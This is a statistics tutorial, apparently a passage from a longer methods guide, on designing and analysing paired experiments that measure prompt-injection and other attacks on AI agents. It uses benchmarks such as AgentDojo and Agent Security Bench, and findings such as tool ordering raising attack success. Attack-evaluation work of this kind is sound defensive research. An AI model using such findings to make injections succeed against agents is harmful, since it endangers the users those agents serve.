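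Kotawala measured the ICC of paired differences between models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects. The median was only 0.001, but each subject has about 859 questions, so even small correlations matter. For one pair of models the ICC was 0.036, which gives a design effect of 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap between them from 432 to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

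The choice of clusters affected whether the benchmark was large enough. It was too small for four of nine comparisons if the questions were independent, for six with subjects as clusters, and for all nine when Kotawala grouped questions by how many models got them right. That last grouping is hard to defend as a source of dependence because it was based on the outcomes. An evaluator should define clusters by how the tasks were made, before seeing any results.

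### Averages, robust errors and flips of whole clusters

Suppose we run each of ten tasks under six attacks and pair all six attacked runs with the same clean run of that task. The table counts the pairs in which only the clean run completed the task. There were no pairs in which only the attacked run completed it.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs out of six | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 each |

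In 18 of 60 pairs, the clean run completes the task and the attacked run does not. The reverse never happens, so the attack lowers the completion rate by 30 percentage points. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.000008, but it assumes that the 18 pairs are independent.

The simplest remedy is to average the six differences within each task and analyze the ten averages. Their standard deviation is 39 points, so the standard error is 39/√10, or 12.4 points, compared with 5.9 if the 60 pairs are treated as independent. With only ten values, the interval should use the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives 2 to 58 points. Treating the pairs as independent would have given 18 to 42.

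*INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, takes a similar approach when it reports results by task. Its 26,220 attacked runs from 19 models are spread unevenly, with 314 to 742 runs per task. For each task, it first averages each model's runs and then averages the models with equal weight, so a model with many runs doesn't dominate. When clusters differ in size, averaging by cluster measures a slightly different quantity from averaging over all cases. Banking tasks make up 23% of *AgentDojo*'s attacked cases but only 16% of its user tasks, so an attack that works mainly on banking will look weaker in an average over tasks than in an average over cases.

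Cluster-robust standard errors keep every pair at its original weight. With d for the difference of one pair, d̄ for the average over all n pairs, and an outer sum over clusters, the formula that Miller gives for paired data amounts to

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ (sum of d − d̄ within the cluster)² ).

If differences within a cluster tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring, which makes the clustered standard error larger. In the ten-task example, this error is 11.7 points, and a common correction for few clusters, √(10/9), raises it to the same 12.4. Miller also compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of real models. The clustered error was 1.1 times as large on one reading benchmark and 3.05 times as large on another, where several questions share a passage. A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, such as the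 one in Chandrahas's library, serves the same purpose.

These methods help only if the clusters group together the runs that depend on each other. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested web agents by placing one false article at the top of the search results. It used 587 questions about four invented worlds, each asked ten times with the article and ten times without it, and the accuracy of GPT-5 fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The reported intervals are clustered by world and run number, which puts the ten answers to one question into ten different clusters. The intervals therefore miss the dependence between repeats of the same question, which clustering by question would capture. No such correction would erase a fall of 47 points, but it could erase one of two or three.

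The sign-flip test can also respect clusters, by reversing all the differences in a cluster together. In the ten-task example, flipping tasks F to J changes nothing, and the differences in the other five tasks all point in the same direction, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. The t-based interval just excluded zero. Both methods are approximate for an average effect with so few tasks and such lopsided data, and neither gives a p-value near 0.000008.

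### Tool order, tested again by scenario

Bounite and Iklassov used cluster-level flips to check their comparison of sorted and reverse-sorted tool lists. The 400 cases of Agent Security Bench come from only ten scenarios, such as a financial analyst or a medical adviser, with 40 cases in each. The table shows the three agents for which tool order made a significant difference when each case was treated as the unit of analysis. The p-values include Holm's correction for seven agents.

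| Agent | Attacks that succeed only with the sorted list / only with the reversed list | p by case | Scenarios with more / less attack success when sorted | p by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 / 9 | 2 × 10^−15 | 9 / 1 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 / 2 | 0.000005 | 8 / 0 | 0.047 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33 / 7 | 0.0002 | 6 / 2 | 0.41 |

Without the correction for seven agents, the two p-values for Mistral Nemo would be about 0.00004 and roughly 0.1, so the correction doesn't explain the difference between 0.0002 and 0.41.

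Sorting changed more outcomes for Mistral Nemo than for Llama 3.1 70B, but only the Llama result remains significant in the scenario test. Eight scenarios shifted for each agent. All of Llama's shifted in the same direction, while two of Mistral Nemo's shifted in the opposite direction from the other six. The server was deterministic, so the order definitely changed 40 of Mistral Nemo's outcomes on this benchmark. The scenario test is meant to assess whether a sorted list would also help attackers in new scenarios, and ten scenarios leave that open. With only ten, the test's smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.014 after the correction, which limits what it can detect.

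### A model with one row per run

Averaging and robust errors give one effect with one interval. A mixed-effects model also estimates how much the effect varies between tasks and between attack texts, and it can handle both kinds of cluster at once. For a yes-or-no outcome such as task completion, with p for the probability that a run completes its task, the model could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + task + batch + attacked × (β + task effect + text).

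The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The variable "attacked" is 1 in attacked runs and 0 in clean ones, so the terms in brackets vanish for a clean run. The other terms are:

- α, the log-odds of completing a typical task in a clean run.
- task, the task intercept, which is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones.
- batch, a shift common to all runs that shared a server session, a day or a hash seed. It can be separated from the attack only if each batch contains runs from both arms.
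- β, the average effect of the attack.
- task effect, the amount by which the attack is stronger or weaker on this task. Statisticians call it a random slope.
- text, the strength of this particular attack text.

The single numbers α and β are fixed effects. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero, and the fitting program estimates the width of each curve. In the notation of R's lme4, a widely used program for such models, this is

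completed ~ attacked + (1 + attacked | task) + (0 + attacked | text) + (1 | batch).

With α = 1.4 and β = −1, ignoring batch and text, different tasks would behave like this:

| Task | Task intercept | Task effect | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Easy | +1.2 | 0 | 93% | 83% | 10 |
| Hard | −1.4 | 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Vulnerable | 0 | −1.5 | 80% | 25% | 55 |
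| Resistant | 0 | +1.0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The data file has one row per run, not one per pair. With one clean run per task, *AgentDojo* gives 97 + 629 = 726 rows. Because each clean run appears only once, the model automatically accounts for its being shared by several pairs. An evaluator who lists a clean run next to every attacked run gets 1,258 rows, of which 532 are copies that the program treats as additional runs.

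Recent AI studies mostly use simpler mixed-effects models. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct medical answers under pressure, gives each question and each model its own intercept because ordinary logistic regression would understate the standard errors. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) models the success of 20,812 attacks with a separate intercept for each risk domain, instruction template and target model. Neither analysis lets the effect under study vary between groups.

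### Partial pooling

The bell curves affect the estimates for single tasks. An evaluator could estimate the attack's effect on each task from that task's runs alone, which is noisy, or assume the same effect everywhere, which is wrong. A mixed model takes a weighted compromise called partial pooling. In a simplified version on the percentage scale,

pooled estimate = average effect + w × (task's own effect − average effect)

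w = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + squared standard error for this task).

Suppose the attack lowers completion by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks, but on one task it appears to lower completion by 60 points. With five runs per arm, the standard error for that task is about 28 points, so w is 0.11 and the pooled estimate is 20 points. With 50 runs per arm, w rises to 0.56 and the pooled estimate rises to 40 points.

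Partial pooling matters when a team wants to know which tasks an attack harms most. The tasks with the largest raw differences are mostly there by chance, and partial pooling corrects for this by pulling estimates towards the average. But that can also hide a task that really is unusual, so it is worth running a task with a large raw drop more times before dismissing it.

### Why the task-specific effect has to stay in

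Leaving out the task effect makes the average look too certain. For T tasks with R runs per arm, on the percentage scale,

variance of the average effect = (variance of the task effects)/T + (chance variance of one pair)/(T × R).

A model without task effects includes only the chance variation between runs. For example, suppose an experiment has 20 tasks, task effects with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a chance variance of 0.40 per pair. With ten runs per arm, the true standard error is 6.3 points, but the model without task effects gives 4.5. If the attack's average effect over all such tasks is zero, the evaluator will find a significant effect in about 17% of experiments instead of 5%. With 100 runs per arm, the two standard errors are 4.7 and 1.4, and the false alarm rate is about 55%. More runs make the problem worse because they reduce only the error from chance variation,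 which the model already includes.

*ASCII Attack* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The study compared one way of framing harmful requests with control requests on eleven models. Its planned analysis had intercepts for the topics but no model-specific effects. When the researchers let the effect vary by model and topic, the estimate was 1.02 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.47. The usual interval ran from 0.11 to 1.93. The researchers also calculated a wider interval, because eleven models provide only ten degrees of freedom. It ran from −0.02 to 2.06, which narrowly includes zero.

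The effect had a standard deviation of 1.19 between models. If it is normally distributed, the framing would lower attack success on about one model in five. This estimate is more useful to someone choosing a model than whether the interval includes zero. An analysis without model-specific effects could describe these eleven models, but it couldn't support a claim about models in general.

Psychologists have argued over random slopes since 2013, when *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, by Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily, recommended including every slope the design allows because tests without them give too many false alarms. *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (Matuschek and colleagues, 2017) replied that this reduces power when the true variation is small, and proposed keeping a slope only if the data support it. For attack experiments, including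 every slope seems the safer default, because injected text rarely affects all tasks equally and omitting the slope then raises the risk of a false alarm. But estimating the slope takes repeated runs. With one clean and one attacked run per task, the mixed-effects model can't separate a task-specific effect from chance, and the evaluator is better off analyzing task-level differences.

A cluster bootstrap offers some protection when a mixed-effects model lacks a random slope. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzed a test of whether AI models do worse on mathematics problems after someone changes the names and numbers. Its statistical model has an intercept for each problem template but no template-specific effect. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole templates 2,000 times and refitting the model each time. If changed numbers hurt performance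 on some templates much more than on others, the estimates vary more between resamples and the interval widens.

### When the fit fails

A mixed model needs enough clusters to estimate how much they vary. If an evaluator tests five attack texts, the standard deviation of their strengths is estimated from only five values. Even if those strengths were measured perfectly, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With so few texts, it is often better to treat them as fixed, give each its own coefficient, and limit the conclusion to those five.

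Programs sometimes report a singular fit, in which a variance is estimated as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. This usually means that there are too few data to support the model. It is not evidence that the attack affects all tasks equally, and an evaluator who responds by deleting the task effect is treating it as if it were. A less drastic option is to drop only the correlation between a task's difficulty and its vulnerability, then compare the resulting interval with one computed from task averages.

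Outcome rates near 0% or 100% cause a different problem. Suppose the attacker's goal comes about in 0 of 97 clean runs and 150 of 629 attacked runs. No finite β fits the zero, so the program prints an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error, so the result may not be significant even when the evidence is overwhelming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* instead uses likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well the model fits with and without a term and are more reliable in this situation. In this example, though, the evaluator hardly needs to include the clean runs in the model. A model of the attacked runs alone gives the attack success rate and its variation between tasks, and the base rate is probably below about 3%, given zero occurrences in 97 clean runs.

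### From odds back to percentage points

The coefficient β is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so raising e to the power β gives the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3.5 means that an outcome is about 3.5 times as likely only when the outcome is rare. Odds ratios also change when an analyst averages over tasks, as in the 100-task example, where the ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.7.

Two kinds of task are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the clean completion rate is 95% on half the tasks and 20% on the other half, and the attack divides the odds of completion by 3.5 on every task.

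| | Clean | Attacked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 95% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 7% | 3.5 |
| All tasks | 57.5% | 45.6% | 1.6 |

The attack changes the odds by the same ratio on every task, but the overall odds ratio is smaller. More variation in difficulty would shrink the overall ratio further, so the same attack can have different overall ratios on two benchmarks only because one has a wider range of difficulty. The overall drop in percentage points, 12 here, is the average of the drops on the two kinds of task.

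To get percentage points from a fitted model, the evaluator uses it to predict every task's completion probability with and without the attack, averages each set of predictions, and subtracts one average from the other. For a claim about new tasks, the evaluator draws new task intercepts and task effects from the fitted bell curves and uses them in the same calculation. Repeating the calculation over many plausible parameter values gives an interval.

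Setting the random effects to zero, instead of averaging over them, gives the attack's effect on a task of typical difficulty. In the model above, with α = 1.4 and β = −1, that effect is a fall from 80% to 60%. If the task intercepts have a standard deviation of 2 and the attack effect in log-odds is the same on every task, the average over all tasks falls only from 70% to 56%. The average falls less because many tasks are so easy or so hard that the attack barely changes them, while a typical task is hit nearly as hard as any. Reporting the 20-point drop as the overall effect would overstate it by almost half.

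### Conditional logistic regression

The bell curve for task difficulty is an assumption, and benchmarks often contain one group of tasks that always succeed and another that always fail. Conditional logistic regression assumes no shape for the distribution of difficulty. It holds the number of successes on each task fixed and uses only which runs succeeded, so the task's difficulty cancels out. Suppose a task has one clean run and six attacked runs, and two of the seven fail. There are 21 ways to place the two failures, and 15 of them put both in the attacked runs. If the attack has no effect, all 21 are equally likely, so the probability that both failures are in attacked runs is 15/21, or 71%.

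With one run per arm, the method reproduces the ratio of discordant pairs, 14/4 = 3.5. Ordinary logistic regression with a separate coefficient for every task gives 3.5² = 12.25 instead, because it has to estimate 100 task difficulties from two runs each, and the errors in those estimates don't average out as more tasks are added.

Because the model cancels the task difficulties, it can't predict completion rates or express the attack's effect in percentage points. It also drops tasks on which every run ended the same way. In its basic form, it assumes that the attack multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, so it is overconfident in the same way as a mixed model without task effects. It suits an experiment with few runs per task and one clear question about the direction of the effect. If readers will compare the result with a cost or a threshold, the mixed model or plain task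 averages are more informative.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian mixed model gives each parameter a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values seem plausible before the data are seen. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. The prior keeps estimates finite when the clean arm has no successes, and keeps variance estimates from being exactly zero when there are few clusters.

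*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such models as a general framework for AI evaluations. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It argues that t-tests and similar methods need 20 to 30 data points per group, which expensive agent evaluations often can't provide. The HiBayES software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation program.

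One of their examples has 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The tested model answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all answers would give 78%, because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, as would averaging the two domain scores. When an attack benchmark has suites of unequal size, the evaluator also has to decide which average the claim is about, even with a hierarchical model.

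The same example shows why the choice of prior matters. Its prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, but the two domains differed by about 1.8. With thousands of answers, the data outweighed the prior. In an experiment with five runs per task, a prior that narrow on the task-specific attack effect would nearly remove the effect from the model, and so would make the average look too certain. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a Bayesian study of jailbreaks with 363 prompts and 18 human raters, uses looser priors. Its prior for fixed effects has a standard deviation of 2, which allows odds ratios up to about 50 in either direction. Refitting the model with priors twice as wide shows whether a conclusion depends on the priors.

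Luettgau and colleagues also suggest comparing two models by their posterior intervals. Under their rule, the models differ if the intervals don't overlap and are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, while a partial overlap is inconclusive. This rule is a poor fit for paired experiments. In the 100-task example, the separate 95% intervals are about 72% to 88% for clean runs and 61% to 79% for attacked runs. They partially overlap, so the rule is inconclusive, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero because the separate intervals include variation in task difficulty that pairing removes.

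The equivalence part of the rule is riskier. If one agent completes 5 of 10 runs and another 500 of 1,000, the narrow interval lies inside the wide one, but the first agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. It is sounder to compute the posterior of the difference in percentage points and calculate how much of it lies within a range chosen in advance, such as 2 points either side of zero.

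The fitting program draws thousands of parameter values by a random walk, and several walks should all explore the same region. Luettgau and colleagues run four walks and check that they agree using a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1. If a model fails this check, its estimates are not usable, even if they look plausible.

Researchers can also use the data to choose between models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted one model with a separate effect for each task and another with partial pooling across tasks. They chose the pooled model because it better predicted held-out results, then used its predictions for each participant and task to report how many times as likely success was with a language model as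 without one.

Some people who work on small evaluations still use conventional methods instead of Bayesian ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package that does this, although the paper acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. The choice will seldom make much difference to the result for an average attack effect over a hundred tasks. It matters more with a dozen tasks or a handful of attack texts, where the Bayesian interval depends noticeably on the prior and the conventional interval relies on approximations that need more clusters.

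## How much pairing gains in power

The evaluator should calculate how many tasks and runs are needed before starting, because no analysis can make up for an experiment that is too small. Pairing reduces the number needed, by an amount that depends on how strongly the clean and attacked outcomes of the same task are correlated.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let p_c and p_a be the completion rates in the clean and attacked arms. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the earlier formula for the variance of a difference becomes

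V_diff = p_c(1 − p_c) + p_a(1 − p_a) − 2ρ × √(p_c(1 − p_c) × p_a(1 − p_a)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes of a pair. It is 1 if the two runs always agree, and 0 if knowing the clean outcome doesn't help to predict the attacked one. If each arm has separate tasks, the last term is zero. When the two rates are similar, both variances are close to the same value v. The variance of the difference is then about 2v(1 − ρ) with pairing and 2v without it, so independent samples need about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many tasks per arm.

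In the 100-task example, with completion rates of 80% and 70%, both runs succeeded in 66% of pairs. If the runs were independent, both would succeed in only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. The difference of 0.10 is the covariance, and dividing it by √(0.16 × 0.21) gives a correlation of ρ = 0.55. The variance of the difference in completion is 0.16 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.17 per pair, compared with 0.37 if the runs used separate tasks, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 2.2.

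The standard error given with McNemar's test uses the same variance, calculated from the discordant pairs without ρ:

V_diff = share of discordant pairs − (difference in rates)² = 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17.

Many papers publish only a standard error for each arm. Miller gives a formula that combines the two, provided the paper also reports the correlation:

paired standard error = √(SE_c² + SE_a² − 2ρ × SE_c × SE_a).

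With standard errors of 4.0 and 4.6 points and ρ = 0.55, the paired standard error is 4.1 points. Leaving out the correlation would give 6.1.

### Required pairs and the smallest detectable effect

For a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to get there, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. With δ for the effect and N for the number of pairs,

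required pairs = 2.80² × V_diff / δ²

smallest detectable effect = 2.80 × √(V_diff / N).

For 90% power, 3.24 replaces 2.80. At 80% power, detecting a drop of 10 points in the example takes 7.85 × 0.17 / 0.01, or about 134 pairs. With separate tasks for each arm, it takes 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 291 tasks per arm. The paired design therefore needs 134 tasks and 268 runs, while the unpaired design needs 582 tasks and 582 runs. If only 134 tasks exist, and the evaluator attacks half of them and leaves the other half clean, the power falls to 27%.

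These formulas use a normal approximation. The chi-square version of McNemar's test uses a slightly larger variance, 0.18, to decide significance, which raises the required number of pairs to 139. The exact test needs roughly 160. If the tasks come in clusters, the evaluator also has to multiply the number of pairs by the design effect.

For planning, the share of discordant pairs is easier to guess than ρ. The table gives the pairs required for 80% power.

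| Discordant pairs | To detect 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 307 | 71 |
| 20% | 1,737 | 621 | 150 |
| 30% | 2,609 | 935 | 228 |

The approximation is weakest for the 71 pairs in the top right corner. All the discordant pairs there go in one direction, but there are only about seven. The exact test needs at least six to reach significance, so its power is 73%.

If there is no pilot, a reasonable first guess at the discordant share is the rerun floor plus the expected effect. Detecting an attack that breaks 3% of tasks takes 254 pairs if the system is perfectly repeatable. With a rerun floor of 10%, the discordant share rises to about 13%, and detection takes 1,126 pairs.

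The size of the effect limits how much pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. An attack that lowers completion by 10 points must make at least 10% of the pairs discordant, so V_diff can't fall below 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. With completion rates of 80% and 70%, the correlation can't exceed 0.76, and pairing can reduce the number of runs by a factor of at most 4.1.

### Savings measured between models

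Kotawala calculated the saving for five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from a public leaderboard, 40 comparisons in all. Independent samples would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions per model as the paired design. The middle half of the comparisons ranged from 1.60 to 2.75, and the extremes were 1.33 and 5.39. The savings closely followed 1/(1 − ρ). (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired data.)

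To check the paired formula, Kotawala repeatedly drew random samples of the prescribed size from three of these comparisons and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the difference in 80–83% of samples, against a target of 80%. With a fifth fewer questions, it detected the difference in 69–72% of samples, and with a fifth more, in 88–89%.

Kotawala also divides the number of questions a benchmark has by the number the formula requires for the observed gap. By this measure, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions, including every one with a gap of 2 points or less, while every comparison with a gap above 5 points had enough. Kotawala notes that for a single comparison the ratio is only the p-value in another form. A difference that just reaches p = 0.05 has a ratio of 1.96²/2.80², or 0.49. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, an identical repeat would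 be significant only about half the time. To plan a new experiment, the evaluator should enter the smallest effect that would matter into the formula, because an effect observed in a small pilot may be far from the true one.

One shortcut halves the required sample. An evaluator who has only a formula for independent samples might take its answer and multiply by 1 − ρ. A standard measure of effect size for such formulas is Cohen's h,

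h = 2 arcsin √p_c − 2 arcsin √p_a.

Two independent samples need 2 × 7.85/h² tasks per arm, and multiplying that by 1 − ρ works well. The error is to start with 7.85/h², which is the sample needed to compare one arm with a rate already known exactly, and so leaves out the other arm's variance. In the 100-task example, this shortcut gives 67 pairs instead of 134, which lowers the power from 80% to 51%. Kotawala proves that the shortcut's answer approaches half the correct number as the effect gets smaller. In the 40 comparisons, it was between 49% and 56% of the correct number. Kotawala makes no claim about how often published evaluations contain this mistake.

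### Correlations between attacked and clean runs

Kotawala's savings come from comparing two models on the same questions. An attack experiment compares one model with itself, which should raise the correlation between paired results. But a strong attack lowers the correlation by overriding what made a task easy or hard. The discordant counts in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* are enough to calculate the correlation for teams with and without a malicious engineer. The table covers teams without the Fixer, under simplified prompts.

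| Model | Drop in points | ρ | Saving from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 2.4 | 0.95 | 20-fold |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 0.82 | 5.6-fold |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.7 | 0.47 | 1.7-fold |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 0.43 | 1.7-fold |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 0.40 | 1.6-fold |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 53.7 | 0.14 | 1.1-fold |

Pairing saves the most tasks when the attack has the least effect. To detect a drop like Gemma 3 4B's, an evaluator needs about 107 pairs, compared with about 602 tasks per arm if the arms use separate tasks. For the largest Qwen model, with completion rates of 98% and 44%, the correlation between clean and attacked outcomes can be at most 0.14, so pairing saves very little. The small saving doesn't matter there, because about ten tasks per arm would reveal a 54-point drop under either design.

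These correlations are probably higher than most evaluators will see, because greedy decoding removed nearly all randomness between the two runs of a pair. Under the original, longer prompts, the correlation for Gemma 3 4B was only 0.37. For Hashmi and colleagues' web agent, the correlation is 0.31 with a drop of 24 points, and pairing saves a factor of 1.4.

*Change2Task* (2026) illustrates the gain from pairing when a change does no harm. It builds coding tasks from past changes to software, and it compared outcomes on the original tasks and modern versions of them. Of 3,600 pairs, 1,292 had both versions solved, 1,936 had neither solved, 186 had only the original solved, and 186 had only the modern version solved. The correlation was 0.79, which means that pairing reduced the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 4.7. The 95% interval for the difference extended 1.1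 points either side of zero, and without pairing it would have extended about 2.3.

An evaluator without pilot data could reasonably assume a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 for an attack expected to do serious damage. It is safer to assume too low a correlation, which adds some runs, than too high a one, which can leave the experiment too small to be conclusive.

### When the attacker's goal never occurs in clean runs

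Pairing adds no power to a comparison of attack success rates (ASR) if the attacker's goal is never met without the attack. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four agents under two system prompts on 36 *AgentDojo* tasks. Each task had an original version, a version with a harmless edit and nine hostile versions. The attacker's goal was met in none of the 288 original runs and none of the 288 runs with a harmless edit.

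If clean runs never reach the goal, every clean outcome is zero, and subtracting it leaves the attacked outcome unchanged. The variance of the difference is then p_a(1 − p_a), with no covariance to subtract. With an ASR of 20% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points whether the clean runs used the same tasks, used other tasks or were skipped. Pairing still gains little when the base rate is small. If the goal comes about in 2% of clean runs and 20% of attacked ones, the correlation can't exceed 0.29 and pairing can't cut the variance by more than a factor of 1.2.

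Clean runs are still needed to show that the base rate is near zero, and for this it is better to run many tasks once each than a few tasks many times. If the 288 original runs were independent, their true rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 36 tasks, and if all the runs of a task tend to share an outcome, the upper bound for new tasks could be as high as 3/36, or about 8%.

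The same clean runs are still useful for measuring task completion, because outcomes vary in both arms. Pairing also helps with ASR when both arms contain attacks, as in a comparison of defended and undefended agents. Some cases are easier to attack than others with or without the defence, so outcomes are correlated between arms.

### Task noise and run noise

The previous section split the variance of the average effect into a part from the tasks and a part from chance. With the chance part separated by arm, K runs per arm on each of N tasks give

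variance = (1/N) × [V_task + (V_clean + V_attacked)/K].

- V_task is the variance of the true effect between tasks. A task's true effect is the difference between its long-run success rates in the two arms.
- V_clean is the variance of a single clean run around its task's long-run rate. It equals p(1 − p), averaged over tasks.
- V_attacked is the same quantity for attacked runs.

For a given task, runs in the two arms are independent unless a shared sampling seed couples them, so their noise adds. Task difficulty cancels in the subtraction, so tasks add noise only to the extent that the attack affects them differently. Miller's version of the formula allows a different number of runs in each arm by using separate terms, V_clean/K_c and V_attacked/K_a. The bracketed expression replaces V_diff in the formulas for the required number of pairs and the smallest detectable effect.

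Miller illustrates the formula with 198 questions and a run noise of 1/6 in each arm. Going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, Miller sets the task term to 1/9, while the stated assumptions, a variance of 1/12 in each arm and a correlation of 0.5, give 1/12. The corrected effects are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Because of the same error, Miller gives 969 in another example as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference with no run noise, when the correct number is 727.

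Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models, and calls them data noise (from the choice of questions) and prediction noise (from the randomness of the answers). Prediction noise was larger in most comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for checkpoints of two related training runs.

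Averaging repeated answers can therefore add a lot of power. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang gives these rough figures:

| Analysis | Standard error | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
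| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also found a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question. The variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. Two independent samples would have twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5, in line with Kotawala's median saving. The 100-task example also fits, since its variance of 0.17 lies between the values of p(1 − p) for the clean rate (0.16) and the attacked rate (0.21). The rule fails for multiple-choice tests on which models mostly guess, because guesses are nearly independent, so pairing gains little.

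Run noise is less certain to dominate in attack experiments, where the effect can vary widely between tasks. In the *AgentDojo* replays by Jia and colleagues, V, the share of the variance that lies between episodes, can substitute for the task term if the attacker's goal never occurs in clean runs. Under that assumption, even unlimited reruns would reduce the variance by only 9% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, but by 38% for the same model with reasoning and 70% for the Nemotron model.

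Lowering the temperature does not replace reruns. Miller considers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which earlier gave a question term of 1/12 and an answer term of 1/6. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. The answer term disappears, but the question term triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and reruns can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same tradeoff in real data from a code-reasoning benchmark, where question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, with a similar total.

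### Estimating the two kinds of noise from a pilot

A pilot with several runs per arm can estimate all three terms, but V_task needs a correction. The observed effect on each task contains run noise, so the observed effects vary more than the true ones. The evaluator has to subtract the excess:

V_task ≈ variance of the observed task effects − (V_clean + V_attacked)/K.

V_clean and V_attacked are estimated from the variation between runs of the same task, with K − 1 instead of K in the denominator. Suppose a pilot has five runs per arm, the observed effects have a variance of 0.058, V_clean is 0.06 and V_attacked is 0.08. The estimate of V_task is then 0.058 − (0.06 + 0.08)/5 = 0.03. Without subtracting the run noise, the estimate would be 0.058, almost twice as large.

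Adding tasks doesn't remove this bias, because every task's estimate contains it. In a test by Wang with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. The corrected estimate can be negative in a small pilot. This means that run noise is much larger than any variation in the effect, but the variation may still be above zero.

### More tasks or more reruns

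The pilot's three terms add up to 0.17, the variance in the 100-task example. Suppose the evaluator can do 1,000 runs, 500 in each arm. These runs can cover many tasks once or fewer tasks several times.

| Tasks | Runs per arm on each task | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points |
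| 50 | 10 | 3.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 25 | 20 | 3.8 points | 10.8 points |

If adding tasks takes no extra effort, one run per arm on as many tasks as possible is always best. Every row has the same run noise, but fewer tasks mean more task noise. Still, a few reruns per task lose little power, and two runs per arm raise the smallest detectable effect by only 0.4 points.

Good tasks usually do cost something, since someone has to write them, build the environment and check the scorer. The number of runs per arm that gives the most precision for the money is then

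K = √( (V_clean + V_attacked)/V_task × cost of a new task / cost of one pair of runs ).

If a new task costs as much as 20 runs, or ten pairs, K is √(4.67 × 10), or about 7. For the price of 3,400 runs, the evaluator can write 100 tasks, run each seven times per arm, and detect an effect as small as 6.3 points. If the evaluator spends the same money on 154 tasks with one run per arm, the smallest detectable effect is 9.3 points.

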